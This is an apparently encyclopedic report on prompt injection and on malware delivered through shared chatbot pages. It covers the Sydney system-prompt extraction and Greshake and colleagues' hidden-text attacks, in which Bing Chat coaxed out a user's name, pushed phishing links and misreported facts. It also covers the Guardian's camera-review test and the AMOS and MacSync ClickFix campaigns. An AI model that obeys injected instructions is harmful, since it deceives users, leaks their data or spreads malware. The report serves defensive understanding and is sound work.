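# Prompt Injection and Malicious Content Delivered Through AI Chatbots

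## How outside text reaches a chatbot and its user

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker gets the model to follow instructions that the attacker has no authority to give. These instructions are usually plain sentences. The attacker may type them into the chat or leave them on a web page, in an email or in a calendar entry that the chatbot later reads for someone else.

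Attackers can also reach people through a chatbot without injecting anything. Several chatbot companies let any user, including criminals, publish a conversation, a small app or a custom chatbot on the company's own website. Like injection, this can lead a person to click a bad link or run a harmful program, but it exploits people's trust in a familiar web address rather than the way models process text.

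Prompt injection was mostly a curiosity when chatbots worked only on what their users typed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that a conversation in current products may include content from many sources, including the internet.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted to numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model predicts which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. Anything that influences the answer has to be in that sequence.

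When a person types a question, the chatbot's software combines it into a single text with the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the earlier turns of the conversation. If the model calls a tool, such as a web search, the software runs it and appends the result to the same text. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists the same parts and adds that the fetched material can include emails, product reviews and support tickets.

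The software inserts special markers, or role tags, that identify each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, not as commands. The paper traces the tags to a workaround for early models, which only continued text and might respond to a simple sum with another sum. To get answers, people laid out prompts like a script, with a line for the user and a line for the assistant. Companies later turned the script into formal tags, which became the main way to separate trusted from untrusted text.

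However, tags are only more tokens. A model learns during training to give them weight, but no separate mechanism makes it follow them. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the first step of processing, where the model looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The word "delete" gets the same embedding in a user's order as in a news article quoting someone else's, so the model has to work out the difference from context.

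Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text affected which role a model assigned to it more than the text's role tag did, in four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text inside different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The probes still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent, although it should have been almost zero if the tags alone determined the role.

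In a further test of 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues asked the model to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The model sent the file in 2 percent of attempts where the probes rated the command least user-like and in 70 percent where they rated it most user-like. The researchers did not probe the largest commercial models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

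A model can resist such a command because it detects that the text came from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely mostly on resemblance, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks with new wording.

### A page summary from request to answer

Suppose a person gives a chatbot the address of a village fête's web page and asks for a summary. Near the bottom, the organisers have added a line asking AI systems to end any summary by mentioning the lemon cake.

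The model cannot open the page itself. It produces a request in a set format, and the software around it fetches the page, removes most of the layout and keeps the text. This can remove cues that a human reader would have, so a line in tiny print, or in white letters on a white background, may look the same as everything else. The software adds the text to the sequence with a tool label, and the model starts predicting an answer. The sequence now contains two requests, one from the person for a summary and one from the organisers for a word about cake.

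The answer may leave the line out or end with a warm sentence about the lemon cake. It may also mention that the page contains a note for AI systems, which is arguably the most accurate summary. The outcome depends on the wording, on the model's training and partly on chance. Chatbots normally pick at random among the likely next tokens, so the same page can produce different answers on different tries. The software displays the answer in the chatbot's usual layout, and unless the answer mentions the note, the person cannot tell that the sentence about cake began as somebody's instruction.

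With a false claim in place of the cake, or a link to a fraudulent login page, every step would run the same way.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the person using the chatbot types the injected text. That person is entitled to ask questions but not to rewrite the developer's instructions, and the victim is usually the developer. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to reply to any mention of remote work. The software developer Simon Willison collected some of the results in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which shows that users got the bot to reveal its original instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president.

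In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the chatbot reads for its user, as the fête's organisers did. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the one prompting the model. When a chatbot retrieves documents, an attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot, and the victim can be a user who made an ordinary request. The victim can also be an organisation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

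Users can also pass outside text to a chatbot without realizing it. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that adds hidden text to whatever a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the passage into a chatbot along with a question, the attacker's text becomes part of the user's own message.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its maker forbids, and it need not involve a third party's text. In a March 2024 post, part of the series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison wrote that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. The difference matters to anyone buying protection. Willison gives the example of an email that asks a personal assistant program to forward the latest sales figures to an outside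 address. A filter trained on jailbreaks might not flag this request, because it is an attack only when it comes from someone other than the user.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chatbots keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides those rules by injection has also jailbroken the chatbot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification in the blog archive *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*.

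### The name and the comparison with SQL injection

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published the report that September. The name appeared on 13 May, when a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used the words "prompt-injection attack" in asking whether services that wrap GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection. Willison proposed the same name on 12 September, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside it instead. In one example, GPT-3 did this even though Goodside had warned it that the passage might contain tricks. Willison's post popularised the term, and Willison (2025) credited the May tweet with coining it.

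SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A careless website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a user name, into a ready-made command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and could even delete the whole table of users. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database never interprets that text as part of the command.

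In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately, and that injections in the data still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the post saying that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

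In a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind that SQL injection has. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, but inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete cure. He prefers to compare an LLM to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what the software around the model can do. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges at that moment than the stranger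 has.

Researchers have nonetheless tried to build the missing separation, most simply with separators, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

Zverev and colleagues changed the model itself. Tokens in instructions keep their usual embeddings, while tokens in data have theirs changed by a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. The same word therefore has a different representation in each role, from the first layer onward. On the text portion of BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, the share of test cases in which the injection worked fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on average across their models. On one part of another benchmark, StruQ, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent.

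That is a real gain, especially since Zverev and colleagues did not train the models on any examples of attacks. But it still falls far short of a parameterised query, where the corresponding figure is zero by design. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the method requires the software to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do that, but it is harder for a general chatbot, because its user may paste in a document and reasonably ask it to carry out the instructions inside.

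### Content on the company's own website

An attacker can also use a chatbot service to host malicious content. Several services let users publish a conversation, a small app or a custom chatbot as a web page that other people can open. The attacker opens an ordinary account and publishes a page that looks like help with a common problem. The company serves the page from its own domain. The attacker still has to bring in readers, and can do that through search results, paid adverts or messages.

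When someone opens a shared conversation, the server sends stored text without needing to run a model, and no model follows an order from the wrong person. A custom chatbot does run a model, but it runs on instructions that its creator was allowed to write. A defence that looks for injected instructions in fetched material therefore doesn't address either case. The attacker deceives the reader, who sees a genuine web address and may mistake the page for the company's advice or for the chatbot's own answer to an honest question, although the address shows only where the page is stored.

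ClickFix attacks persuade people to paste and run a harmful command on their own computer by presenting it as a repair or an installation step. The command may download an infostealer, malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The trick suits chatbots because people already go to them for commands to copy, so a page of technical instructions on a chatbot's website does not look out of place.

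### What attackers control and what can follow

An attacker seldom needs to break into anything. A comment under somebody else's listing may be enough, and anyone can send an email.

| What the attacker controls | How it reaches a person | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A web page, or a comment or review on someone else's page | The chatbot fetches the page for a search or summary | A false answer, a biased recommendation or a phishing link |
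| An email or calendar entry | The chatbot reads the inbox or diary for its user | Exfiltration of private messages, or an action the user did not request |
| Code in a public repository | A coding assistant takes it in as context | Malicious code among the assistant's suggestions |
| A shared conversation, app or custom chatbot | The reader opens it on the chatbot company's website | Malware instructions that the reader follows |
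| An advert | A search engine displays it to people looking for help | A visit to the attacker's page or shared conversation |

False answers can be subtle. Greshake and colleagues list wrong summaries, missing sources and undisclosed advertising as examples, and expect people to be fooled partly because chatbots sound so confident. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot searching for apartments recommends one because its listing contains an injection, regardless of what the user wanted. The same confident tone helps phishing, which lures people into giving away passwords or payment details. Greshake and colleagues note that ChatGPT could turn injected text into a clickable link whose visible words hide the real address.

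Exfiltration, which means sending private data to an attacker, requires more of the chatbot. A system is at risk if it meets the three conditions Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it can see private data, it reads text from strangers, and it can send something to the outside. A translation program with none of the user's data can at worst produce a silly translation. An email assistant meets all three conditions in its normal work. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks one to answer the overnight mail, and it shares the user's bank statements with an attacker. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that can delete files or make purchases can do damage without sending any data out.

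OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. The email in OpenAI's example misleads the model with false information and need not include an explicit order to disregard earlier instructions. A filter that searches for telltale phrases will tend to miss a message that gives a plausible reason for its request.

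## Hidden text in web pages: Bing Chat and ChatGPT search, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine. The chatbot searched the web and wrote answers from the pages it found. Within days, users had got it to reveal its system prompt, which Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) calls the metaprompt. Researchers then showed that the chatbot could also take instructions from a web page.

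### The extraction of "Sydney"

Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Bing Chat to print its earlier instructions by telling it to ignore them. This was a direct prompt injection, and it affected only Microsoft. Liu's screenshots showed a list of rules for a chatbot codenamed Sydney. According to WinBuzzer (2023), one rule prohibited the chatbot from disclosing that name. Others required it to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, respect the copyright in books and song lyrics, and give answers that were "informative, visual, logical, and actionable".

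A chatbot that prints its own rules may be inventing them, because a list of corporate guidelines is easy to imitate. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the text Liu obtained might be hallucinated or out of date. Liu wrote on 9 February that a date in the text looked odd, but the chatbot seemed to recite similar text every time.

A second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the rules with a different request. MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* reports that von Hagen posed as a developer at OpenAI, which supplied Bing Chat's model. If the chatbot had been inventing the rules, two people using different wording would probably have received different ones, so the matching results suggested that it was copying text from its input. According to BGR, Microsoft's director of communications,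 Caitlin Roulston, then confirmed that the rules were real and said that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat project.

Even a genuine system prompt can mislead people about the product. The Decoder inferred from the 2021 knowledge cutoff in the rules that Bing Chat ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Microsoft later said that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4.

WinBuzzer reported that Bing Chat had apparently stopped revealing the rules by Friday of that week. Within a few months it was also ending the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues noticed this while testing another method of attack, and found that the same kind of text still worked if it came from a web page.

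### Instructions in the page beside the chat

Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. Greshake and colleagues wrote web pages with instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that the browser does not display. They opened these pages from their own computers and chatted with Bing Chat as an unsuspecting user would.

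The researchers did not put any injections on the public web, because real users might have come across them. The Bing Chat tests therefore show only what happened once an attacker's text had reached the model, not whether Bing's search engine would have picked the attacker's page.

For attacks that needed more access, Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. The applications could search, read and send email, look up an address book and save notes, but every tool returned material the researchers had prepared, so no real email was sent. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, which were closer to the email assistants they were worried about.

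| Harm | What the researchers got the system to do | System |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Draw out the user's name and offer a link that would pass it on | Bing Chat and a mock application |
| Fraud | Promise a free gift card and ask the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Offer a malicious link as an update or as further reading | Bing Chat |
| Spread to other people | Forward the injected email to everyone in the address book | Mock application |
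| Lasting control | Save the injected text as a note and follow it again in a new session | Mock application |
| Manipulated answers | Give wrong summaries, slanted political answers and undisclosed advertising | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Work on pointless tasks or garble its own searches, leaving questions unanswered | Bing Chat |
| Altered code | Change the suggestions made to a programmer | GitHub Copilot |

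The evidence is weakest for code. The injection worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs, and the researchers could not see how Copilot chose which files to pass to its model.

In the test of information theft, a researcher playing a journalist asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the journalist's plans, job and favourite topics, and whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a "secret online community" with a personal code made from the name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden text contained an instruction to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not mention any topic or technique. In another test, the hidden text contained only an instruction to get the user to follow a link, and Bing Chat presented the link as an urgent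 security update for the browser.

Bing Chat also searched for evidence to support the hidden text. One page contained a hidden instruction to use nothing from *The New York Times*. When the researchers asked about the newspaper, the chatbot replied that the paper had lost its credibility, and cited an article about Twitter removing its verification badge. The article had nothing to do with the paper's accuracy. In a similar test, the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and the chatbot misreported an article it summarised correctly without the injection. The citations, which normally help readers catch false answers, made these answers look better supported.

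Greshake and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate. They left that to later work because the result of a long conversation depends on what the user asks and how the chat develops. They reported only that their injections often worked at the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed. They also did not test whether real people would be fooled, and they acknowledged that some of the chatbot's answers were blatant or hard to believe. The paper is good evidence that these attacks were possible in early 2023, but it does not show how often an attacker would have succeeded.

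The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft and published their prompts, but could not guarantee that others would get the same results because Microsoft controlled the system and kept changing it. They suspected that Bing Chat's filters checked the user's messages and the model's answers, but not the pages the model read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison called the sidebar demonstration "a really clever attack" and described feeding chatbots arbitrary text from untrusted sources as "a huge recipe for trouble".

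Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in November 2023 and has since replaced the model behind it, so nobody can rerun the original tests exactly. In a 2026 experiment, Ye and colleagues showed that newer models still obey some injected instructions.

### The Guardian's camera reviews

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT search in late 2024, at first for paying customers. That December, staff at the British newspaper *The Guardian* tested it with a website they had built. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, it looked like a product review site, and the testers asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there.

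Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reports that the staff began with a control page that had no hidden text, and that ChatGPT read the reviews and gave a normal answer. They then added an instruction to return a favourable review, in text that the accounts describe as the same colour as the background. *The Guardian* wrote that the response with the instruction in place was "always entirely positive", even when the visible reviews were negative.

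In another version, the staff replaced the instruction with hidden, extremely positive fake reviews. These also influenced ChatGPT's summary, although they contained no instructions.

The comparison with a clean page makes this better evidence than a screenshot of one bad answer. However, neither Search Engine Journal nor heise online gives the number of attempts, so it is unclear how many tries "always" refers to. The staff also sent ChatGPT straight to their page. An ordinary shopper would ask about a camera and let the search engine choose the pages, and it might never choose a new and obscure site.

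Search Engine Journal thought that ChatGPT search might have some protection against hidden text because it drew partly on Bing's index, which would presumably exclude pages containing it. But a website can show different pages to different visitors. The security company Tenable built one that served an injection to ChatGPT's search function and a harmless page to other visitors, including Bing. Tenable first sought a security contact on 23 December 2024, the day before *The Guardian* published its results, and no fix was in place when Tenable released its own findings.

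Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom *The Guardian* consulted, saw a high risk that people would create websites just to manipulate chatbots, but thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem. OpenAI did not comment on the test, but according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*, the company said it had measures to block malicious websites and was working to improve them.

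Digital Watch is too generous in also calling the test the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. Bing Chat was already live when Greshake and colleagues manipulated it, although they fed it pages from their own computers. Search Engine Journal also reports that in March 2023 a computer science professor got a chatbot to call him a time travel expert.

ChatGPT remained open to injections from web pages after OpenAI changed its model. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including new indirect injections, and reports that they affected GPT-5, OpenAI's latest model at the time. The attacks targeted private data in users' memories and chat histories, so they do not show whether GPT-5 would have recommended the camera.

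### False content without an instruction

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain manipulated several chatbots without using hidden text. Lily Ray, an expert on search engine rankings, had told him that an ordinary blog post could change what AI tools told people. He published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He claimed a winning total of seven and a half hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

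Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was not. Gizmodo was unsure whether Claude had been more careful or just slower to find the article. The other tools probably found it by searching the web, since training a new model takes far longer than a day.

Germain's article was not prompt injection under the definition used here, because it contained no message for an AI system. The chatbots found a relevant page and reported its contents, which is roughly what their makers designed them to do. Their mistake was treating one man's website as sufficient evidence.

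A model may treat a false claim on a web page as evidence and repeat it in an answer, while a hidden instruction changes the task the model carries out. *The Guardian* produced both effects on the same site. Fake reviews gave ChatGPT false evidence about the camera, and a hidden instruction specified the verdict, which stayed positive despite visible negative reviews.

The text can be hidden or visible, whether or not it contains an instruction. *The Guardian* hid its fake reviews, while anyone could read Germain's boast. Instructions can also be visible, like the village fête's request for a mention of the lemon cake.

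The distinction matters most for defences. If engineers built the missing boundary between data and instructions, so that a model never followed commands from a web page, the hidden command on the camera page would stop working. Germain's article would still work, because the model would correctly classify it as data and then repeat it. A filter that searches pages for commands would also miss the article, because it contains none. Protecting against false content requires judging sources, for example by checking whether anyone independent confirms a claim.

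The hot dog claim had no independent confirmation. Gizmodo found that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so a single page could dominate it. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take the hot dog title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributes her failure to the several pages that by then repeated the original claim, including the BBC report that said it was false.

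When Gizmodo repeated the question after the BBC report, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions and, when pressed, called Germain's victory misinformation. The companies may not have fixed anything, because the web now contained articles explaining the joke. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic policemen by their skill with hula hoops. When the host searched for it during the Scientific American interview, Google's AI Overview described the imaginary officers as real.

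Both companies told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. In May 2026, Google's spam policies began to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, reports that Google called this a clarification of rules it already enforced. A spam policy is at least aimed at the right problem, since it deals with who publishes a page and why, and can apply even when the page contains no command.

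AI search answers continued to draw on false pages. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (July 2026) described finishing an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica and then fearing that he had missed something major. Google's AI answers had drawn on a fictional website belonging to a real company. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil storage business also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas.

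In a criminal case that same summer, the FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as a San Francisco 49ers player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document stating that some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, and that search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he played for the team. These tools had picked up the claim from his social media posts, which were written to fool people and needed no hidden instructions. He also appears to have posted a screenshot of Google's AI Overview on Instagram as proof of his career.

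## Malware instructions on ChatGPT, Grok and Claude pages, 2025 to 2026

Between December 2025 and September 2026, attackers used shared pages on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok to install malware on people's computers. They could publish their claims directly on these pages, so they did not need a chatbot to repeat them. Unlike the Bing Chat and camera review tests, which were demonstrations, these attacks had real victims.

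### A search about disk space

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert about a Mac that was sending out private data. The malware was AMOS (Atomic macOS Stealer), a well-known infostealer. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the analysts traced it to an ordinary Google search, though they had expected something like a phishing email or a fake installer.

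The user had searched for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Links to two conversations, one on ChatGPT's website and one on Grok's, appeared near the top of the results. The user opened the ChatGPT link, read the advice, and pasted a command from it into Terminal, the Mac program that runs typed commands.

The page was a real ChatGPT conversation that an attacker had published with the share feature. It contained numbered steps and an assurance that the clean-up would not touch personal data. But the command downloaded a program that asked for the user's password, used it to take full control of the Mac, and installed AMOS so that it would survive a restart. Besides stealing stored data, this version could replace two cryptocurrency wallet applications with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase.

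The attacks used a new method to deliver existing malware. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* reports that AMOS is part of a service sold to other criminals, and that researchers have tracked it publicly since at least April 2023. AMOS accounted for almost 40 percent of Sophos' protection updates for Macs in 2025. Huntress had not previously seen AMOS attackers use troubleshooting advice formatted as a chatbot's answer.

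Huntress lists five kinds of trust that the attack exploited:

- **Search engine:** People expect the top results to be helpful and vetted.
- **Platform:** The link leads to the genuine ChatGPT or Grok website.
- **Format:** The page looks like any other conversation with the chatbot.
- **Content:** The advice is plausible, because some Mac maintenance does involve Terminal.
- **Behaviour:** People routinely copy commands from programming forums, Apple's support forums and chatbots.

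The list is Huntress's interpretation, and the company did not test which kind of trust mattered most. A malicious post on an ordinary help forum could also exploit users' trust in the search engine and the content, and their habit of copying commands. The chatbot's website added a respected address and a familiar layout.

The victim had to search, click, paste a command and type the Mac's password into a prompt that lacked Apple's usual branding. Huntress leaves out the password when it describes the victim's part. Pasting the command avoided Gatekeeper, a Mac safeguard that checks downloaded applications before they first run but, Huntress notes, does not inspect commands of this kind.

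### What Huntress reproduced

The analysts repeated the search with other wordings, including "free up storage on Mac" and "clear system data on iMac", and the malicious results appeared again. They also found several versions of the ChatGPT conversation. The Grok conversation gave matching instructions in the same reassuring tone. The only significant difference was a slightly different encoded address for the malware.

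These searches are good evidence that somebody targeted common questions about Mac storage. They do not show how many people opened the pages or ran the command. Huntress called the campaign widespread, but its report describes only one victim and gives no page views.

Huntress found similar text on two websites, but it did not try to recreate the conversations by getting two chatbots to write it. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* blurred that distinction.

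Accounts differ on how the links reached the top of Google. Huntress's report attributed their position to search engine poisoning, the manipulation of search rankings, but also said that both links appeared above the organic results, where Google usually puts adverts. Jonathan Semon, who co-wrote the report, later said in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) that the customer had found a sponsored result. A Google spokesperson told IT Brew that the company had suspended the advertising accounts linked to the campaigns.

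The link the victim opened was therefore more likely an advert, though the attackers may also have manipulated the search rankings. If it was an advert, Google could have stopped them, since it has an account and a payment record for each advertiser and can refuse an advert before anyone sees it.

OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew, and xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies." Engadget reported that the ChatGPT link remained in Google's results for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings.

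### Why this was not indirect prompt injection

The Mac user, not a model, followed the instructions in the stored conversation. The user had not asked ChatGPT to read anything, so this was not an indirect prompt injection.

A chatbot might have prevented the infection if the user had asked one about the command. *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025), by the security company Kaspersky, describes a similar attack from the same period, in which a Google advert led to a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The guide also installed AMOS. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the instructions, it answered that they were not safe.

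It is unclear how the attackers got such text into a ChatGPT conversation. Kaspersky says they used carefully designed prompts to make the chatbot produce the guide, then removed the earlier part of the dialogue. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that chat services let users delete conversations or share only selected parts. A reader may therefore see the answer without the messages that led to it.

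Semon told IT Brew that the attacker may instead have used a display feature to bring text from an outside file into the conversation Huntress found, making it look like the chatbot's own answer. Semon called this plausible but did not say Huntress had confirmed it.

None of these reports includes the attackers' original prompts, so it is unclear whether the model composed the harmful command, copied it from the attacker's message, or had no part in writing it. Persuading the model to break a rule against writing malware instructions would be a jailbreak, but a model that only formatted a command without being able to tell its purpose may not have broken any rule. In each case the attacker used their own account, and the victim saw only the published result.

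This uncertainty limits the incident's value as evidence about the safety of ChatGPT's model. Better training might prevent the model from writing such a guide, but would do little about text from outside the model. A check at publication could catch both, since the harmful command has to be on the page for the victim to copy it.

### Whether to call it ClickFix

Huntress wrote in December that the incident was "not ClickFix", referring to the best-known version of that trick, in which people run a command to pass a fake test of whether they are human. Kaspersky called the Atlas campaign a variation of ClickFix because the user still runs a command that downloads and starts malicious code. In August 2026, Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* described the December instructions as "ClickFix-like".

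The December incident counts as ClickFix here because this report defines the term by what the victim does, not by the attacker's excuse. Some security companies use the narrower term InstallFix when the excuse is installing software. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* treats InstallFix as a variant of ClickFix and notes that the page may be a polished guide with no error message or check that the visitor is human.

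A company that counts only fake human-verification tests as ClickFix would leave the December incident out of its figures. Employees trained to distrust those tests may also fail to recognise the same trick in a guide they searched for.

### From GitLab to shared Claude conversations

Attackers used several other publishing features in 2026. All the main campaigns relied on search adverts to bring in readers, but only some required the victim to paste a command.

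| Date | Page on the chatbot's website | What it posed as | Where the adverts appeared | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | Shared Claude conversations | Apple Support instructions | Google | MacSync, an infostealer for Macs |
| May | Web page displayed by ChatGPT | Notice of a ChatGPT outage | Google | Odyssey Stealer on Macs, other malware on Windows |
| July | Claude Artifact | Download page for Claude's desktop app | Bing | SectopRAT |
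| September | Custom chatbot "Plus 5.6" | ChatGPT with limited availability | Google | A remote access trojan |

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* gives the most detailed figures for any of these campaigns. The security company followed the campaign from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The attackers bought Google adverts aimed mostly at people searching for AI programming tools. For the first four weeks, the adverts led to fake download pages on GitLab, a service that hosts code and free websites. From 6 May, they led to shared Claude conversations instead.

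Four days later, Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at the Trendyol Group, publicized such conversations on LinkedIn, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026). The pages were labeled as coming from Apple Support. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Abuse Shared Claude Chats* reports that the security company Zscaler found the attackers did this by choosing "Apple Support" as their Claude display name.

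Readers who followed the instructions pasted a command into Terminal. The command downloaded a program that first checked the Mac for a Russian keyboard layout and stopped if it found one. On other Macs, the program installed MacSync, which stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallet files and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers.

Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, but its detailed figures are "traffic counts", which measure visits, including those by people who closed the page without running the command and so were not infected. The counts for the campaign's six waves total 2,530 visits, about a quarter of which (626) were to Claude conversations. Trend Micro identified at least 45 of these conversations in May and at least 61 in the final wave.

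Trend Micro considers the move to Claude's website a significant escalation because security filters had no suspicious address to block. The concern is reasonable, but the traffic figures do not show that the attackers reached more people. The first wave, on GitLab, received 753 visits in six days, or about 125 a day. The last wave, entirely on Claude's website, received 337 in 25 days, or about 13 a day. The attackers may have bought fewer adverts by then. A Claude page may also have fooled a larger share of its visitors, but Trend Micro does not provide the infection figures for each type of page needed to test this.

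After Trend Micro notified Anthropic, the company banned the accounts and disabled the malicious conversations. Trend Micro reports that Anthropic was adding protections to the sharing feature, but doesn't say what they were. Huntress separately investigated a case in which the victim clicked a sponsored Google result and followed instructions in a Claude conversation posing as an Apple Support guide. Huntress (2026) still listed this type of attack among the notable threats in its July review.

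Attackers also kept using the December method. In August, according to Huntress, researchers at Cato Networks reported shared conversations that offered a fake download of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Victims again arrived through sponsored Google results and pasted a command that installed AMOS.

### A download page on Claude's website

Claude can create small apps and web pages, which Anthropic calls Artifacts, and users can publish them through public links. By February 2026, attackers were using Artifacts to distribute malware. Rescana's *Claude LLM Artifacts Exploited to Distribute Mac Infostealer Malware* cites Moonlock Lab's count of more than 15,600 views for a single malicious Artifact. Like Trend Micro's traffic data, this count does not measure how many people ran the command.

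In July, another Artifact imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that people who searched for the app on Bing saw an advert that linked to Claude's real website, among malicious adverts that linked elsewhere. The Artifact's download button sent them to an outside site that supplied SectopRAT, a program that steals information.

Victims downloaded what they thought was the app they had searched for. They did not have to paste a command, so this was not ClickFix, and advice never to paste commands from a web page would not have protected them.

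Huntress saw the campaign's attack in at least 29 organisations on 21 and 22 July, which makes this count a stronger measure than page views. The real total may be higher, because Huntress sees only part of the internet.

Huntress reported the Artifact to Anthropic, and the page was gone by 22 July, but the outside site continued to cause incidents through August. Anthropic could not remove the malware on that site, and the attackers could still send people to it from elsewhere.

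### A false outage notice on ChatGPT

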